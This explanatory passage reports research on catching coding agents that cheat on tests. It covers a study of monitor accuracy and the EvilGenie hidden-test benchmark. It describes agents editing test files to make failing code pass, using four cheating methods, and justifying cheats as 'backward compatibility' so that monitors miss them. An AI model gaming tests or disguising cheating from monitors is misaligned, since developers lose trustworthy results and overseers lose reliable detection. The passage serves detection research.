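Zhong and colleagues used the labels to test monitors, not to train one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software tasks. The monitor missed some cheating because the agents had justified their code as "backward compatibility". For comparison, the study used successful runs on the unaltered tasks. Some of these runs involved cheating too, since most of the flagged ones that the researchers read by hand had cheated. They would also be poor training examples alongside runs on the altered tasks, because a classifier could separate the two sets by detecting the contradictory test. The label would then again identify the condition rather than the cheating.

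The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting software tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs, while GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their cheating runs. A detector trained on one developer's runs could miss much of another's cheating, so it is still useful to test the detector on models left out of its training data, even when every label is right.

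Hidden tests are a weaker form of the same idea. *EvilGenie* (2025) treats a program as suspect if it passes the tests the agent can see but fails tests the agent can't see. Some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, and in one run Gemini edited the visible test file yet passed every hidden test. The researchers therefore read each flagged run themselves. Both benchmarks cover cheating on programming tests, where a computer can check the outcome. No comparable task makes every label certain for deception, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believed.
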